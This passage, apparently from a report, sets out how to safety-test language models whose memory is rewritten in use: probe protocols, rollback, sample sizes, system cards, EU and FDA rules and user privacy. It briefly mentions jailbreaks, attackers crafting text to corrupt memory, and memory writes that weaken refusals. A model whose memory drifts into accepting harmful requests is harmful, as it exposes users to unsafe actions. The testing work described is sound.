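With the whole conversation in view, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer to only 14.9% of the questions and the expected outdated answer to 64.0%. With StateMem, a memory that marks facts as replaced and records which facts depend on others, these figures were 36.3% and 49.1%. Fan and colleagues regard this improvement as an upper bound, because StateMem and the questions were designed around the same kinds of error. They also chose conversations where a simple rule, such as trusting the most frequent value, gives the wrong answer, so the low scores are not an estimate of everyday errors.

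The tester should record all three kinds of answer, because a memory that rarely gives outdated answers may also rarely give current ones. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a memory called LightMem gave the outdated answer in 14.9% of cases, far less often than StateMem. But it gave the current answer in only 1.2%, because most of its answers were implausible.

### A test protocol

These methods can be combined into a procedure for a model with a writable memory table:

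1. **Fix everything except the memory.** Record the versions of the backbone, writer and software, and save a snapshot of the starting state.
2. **Prepare three states.** One is empty, one holds a history relevant to the test, and one holds an unrelated history of similar length.
3. **Write in batches and ask the same probe questions after each batch.** Switch writing off during the probes so that they don't become part of the memory. Include requests the model should refuse, actions it should confirm first, revised facts and ordinary tasks.
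4. **Repeat the probes as the memory ages**, for example after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 writes.
5. **Set limits in advance.** A newly accepted harmful request, a fall in accuracy beyond a fixed margin or an unusually large change to a row would trigger a full test. So would a new backbone or writer.
6. **Keep snapshots.** If a state fails, return to the last one that passed.

A test should update the memory in batches of the size and order expected in use. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared text memories built step by step with memories built from all the experiences at once. Those built step by step scored 17 to 38 points lower. A tester who filled the memory in a single pass could therefore get a better result than users would.

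Short tests can also favour a design that later falls behind. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) compared a system that regularly tidied its text memory with one that did not. The system that tidied its memory scored one point lower over the first 100 of 400 tasks (a difference of one task), but eight points higher over the last 100.

Tests are more useful if they record how the model approaches a task as well as whether it succeeds. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) separately measures how earlier experience changes an agent's starting point, what it explores and its final result on machine-learning research tasks. An agent might reach the same result with memory as without it, but stop trying alternatives.

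#### Checking each update before accepting it

In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tried the third and fifth steps on a coding agent with a text memory. The agent repaired programs over 12 rounds, and a second model proposed a revised instruction after each round. The system tested the old and new instructions on the same problems. It accepted the new one only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its improvement was above zero on private tests for the current type of problem. The bound also had to be no lower than −0.02 on the other checks, including those for types of problem from earlier rounds. After every decision, the researchers measured the agent on a separate set of hidden problems covering all types.

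These checks did not prevent harm on types of problem the agent had not yet encountered. When it applied each accepted instruction to every type of problem, its average score was 0.713, lower than the 0.775 of an agent that never updated its memory. With the same proposals and decisions, but with each instruction applied only to the type of problem it came from, the average was 0.816. For a hashed table, the equivalent precaution would be to include probes with unrelated content that read the changed rows. The addressing makes it possible to find such probes.

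A check can be useful even if it misses some bad updates. Suppose that 90% of updates raise a score by 0.5 points and 10% lower it by 5. If the system accepts them all, the average change is 0.45 − 0.50, a loss of 0.05 points per update. A check that rejects half of the harmful updates and none of the others turns this loss into a gain of 0.20 points. Now suppose that two checks each miss 10% of harmful updates. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they both miss the same updates.

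#### Snapshots and rollback

If a state passes its probes but fails after another 100 writes, an operator can look for the cause by restoring the earlier snapshot and repeating half of the writes. Halving the range each time finds the responsible write in about seven tests, provided that a single write caused the failure and the failure persists once it appears. This search cannot find a single cause for a change that built up gradually over many writes. Repeating the writes on different hardware may also produce a slightly different state.

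Storage limits how many snapshots an operator can keep. MemT's state is 42 MB, so keeping a daily snapshot of a state that size for 30 days takes 1.26 GB per user, or 1.26 petabytes for a million users. A patch on a hashed table could need less, because the operator would only have to store the rows that changed since the previous snapshot.

Rollback removes good writes along with bad ones. It can also restore data the user asked the system to delete, so a deletion has to apply to every saved snapshot as well as the current state.

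Researchers have tried most of the parts of this protocol, but not together:

| Part | With text memory | With memory inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison states | With and without memory, Asawa and colleagues and Liang and colleagues | Empty, relevant and unrelated, Wu |
| Fixed probes after updates | Cheng, Du and colleagues, Dong and colleagues | Accuracy and drift after each of seven tasks, Wu |
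| Increasing memory age | Dong and colleagues, *Memory as a Controlled Process* | Up to 35,000 writes, Wu |
| Limits on updates | Cheng, Du and colleagues | A cap on row size, proposed by Wu but not tested |
| Return to an earlier state | *The Past Is Prologue*, which keeps the better of two memories | Clearing selected rows, Wu |

Wu's probes measured knowledge and ability. In the table, only the comparison by Liang and colleagues targets unsafe actions. Repeating it with a memory table would fill the largest gap.

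### How many memory states to test

Running 200 probes on a million users' states every day would take 200 million test runs, so an operator would have to test a sample. If a fraction p of all states would fail the probes, the chance that n randomly drawn states all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. So if 300 random states all pass, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

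That still allows up to 10,000 failing states among a million users. The sample has to grow in proportion to the precision required:

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | States needed, all passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

One failure among 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. Using more questions per state doesn't replace testing more states. If an operator tests 300 states with 100 questions each, the 30,000 answers come from only 300 histories, and a problem in one history may affect many of its answers.

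The same arithmetic applies to updates. Cheng, Du and colleagues accepted 63 instructions in their main series of runs and observed no harmful ones among them. If the 63 were independent, the true rate of harmful acceptances could still be as high as 4.6%. They came from 27 runs of similar tasks, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker.

The bound also holds only for states like those in the sample. If 1% of users have had their memory for over a year, a random sample of 300 contains about three of them. Three passes rule out only failure rates above 63% in that group. The operator would need to sample 300 long-term users separately to get the 1% bound for them. A sample from January doesn't cover states that have received another six months of writes, or states written by a new version of the writer.

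Deliberate attacks are another exception. An attacker looks for text that produces a harmful state, and may find one so rare that random sampling would miss it. Testers who try to break the model therefore also have to try to corrupt its memory.

### Tests of released systems

System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's safety tests, mainly describe one version of the model. According to its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) from earlier testing periods and ran new automated attacks. It also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. For a model with writable memory, an operator could rerun such tests on a sample of filled memory states.

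Aesop Academy (2026) reports that factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% in OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's rebuilt text memory. Like the recall benchmarks above, this figure doesn't measure whether the memory makes the model less careful.

In a narrower test of how memory affects safety, OpenAI gave ChatGPT short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations so that it could recognise when a request was part of a dangerous pattern. According to NeuronFeed, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm in tests spanning several conversations. The quality of ordinary conversations did not meaningfully decline. Testing a model with an empty memory can therefore underestimate its safety in use as well as overestimate it.

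The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. These evaluations tested the written memory itself, and there is no directly equivalent test for a table.

### Does a memory write count as a change in law?

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, goes on the market. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

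Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a feedback loop similar to the self-reinforcement that a memory can cause.

On this reading, an ordinary memory write would probably not require a new assessment if the provider had documented the write rule, its limits and the expected effect on performance. A series of writes that took the system outside those limits might require one. The expected effect would be the hardest part to document, because providers cannot yet reliably predict which answers will change, even though they can state in advance how large a row may become.

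General-purpose models come under separate rules. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, which is one third of the computation used to train the original. Writing to memory with forward passes would normally use far less. But the threshold, which determines who has a provider's duties, is a poor measure of risk, since a few writes could weaken a model's refusals with very little computation. The original provider of a model that poses systemic risk must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life.

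The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical software, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the device with a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The agency's final guidance of December 2024 covers automatic changes, including ones that differ between hospitals or patients.

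A memory for each patient could fit this description, and the test protocol above resembles the validation part of such a plan. An open-ended memory would fit badly, because the plan has to name specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer might argue instead that a memory write doesn't change the device, since software that stores a patient's blood pressure and reads it later has only received new data. This argument is fairly strong for a text note but weaker for a table row that common phrases share, because a write about one symptom could alter how the model processes an unrelated report.

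### Is it acceptable to inspect users' memories?

Testing real states means running probes on memories of private conversations. A table can reveal information even though nobody can read its rows the way they could read a text note. Wu found a faint trace of a stored dialogue in the probabilities of the correct answers, even when the model refused every question about it. Someone with access to a state and a guess about its contents could use such traces as evidence that a conversation took place.

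Testers can instead invent users, generate long histories for them, write those histories to memory and examine the results freely. Most of the benchmarks above work this way, and the method suits tests before release. But 300 passes then put an upper bound on the failure rate only for invented histories, which may lack the habits and odd combinations of topics that cause failures in real ones.

Volunteers can supply real memory states, but people who agree to share them may differ from those who refuse. Someone who talks to a model about an illness or a crime is probably less likely to volunteer, and a failure could matter most in those conversations. Even a large group of volunteers therefore doesn't establish the 1% bound for everyone else.

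A third possibility is to run the test where the memory is stored. The service, or the user's own device if it stores the patch, could load a temporary copy of the state, run fixed probes with writing switched off, and report only whether the state passed. Staff would see neither the memory nor the answers. The probes would need to test the model's behaviour, such as whether it confirms a payment, rather than ask about the user's life, because even a pass or fail on a question about an illness could reveal something. Combining results across users before reporting them would protect individuals further.

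But a count of failures alone doesn't explain them. To find the cause, someone usually has to look at the history that produced the state. The operator could ask the affected user for permission at that point and, if the user declines, restore an earlier snapshot or switch the memory off.
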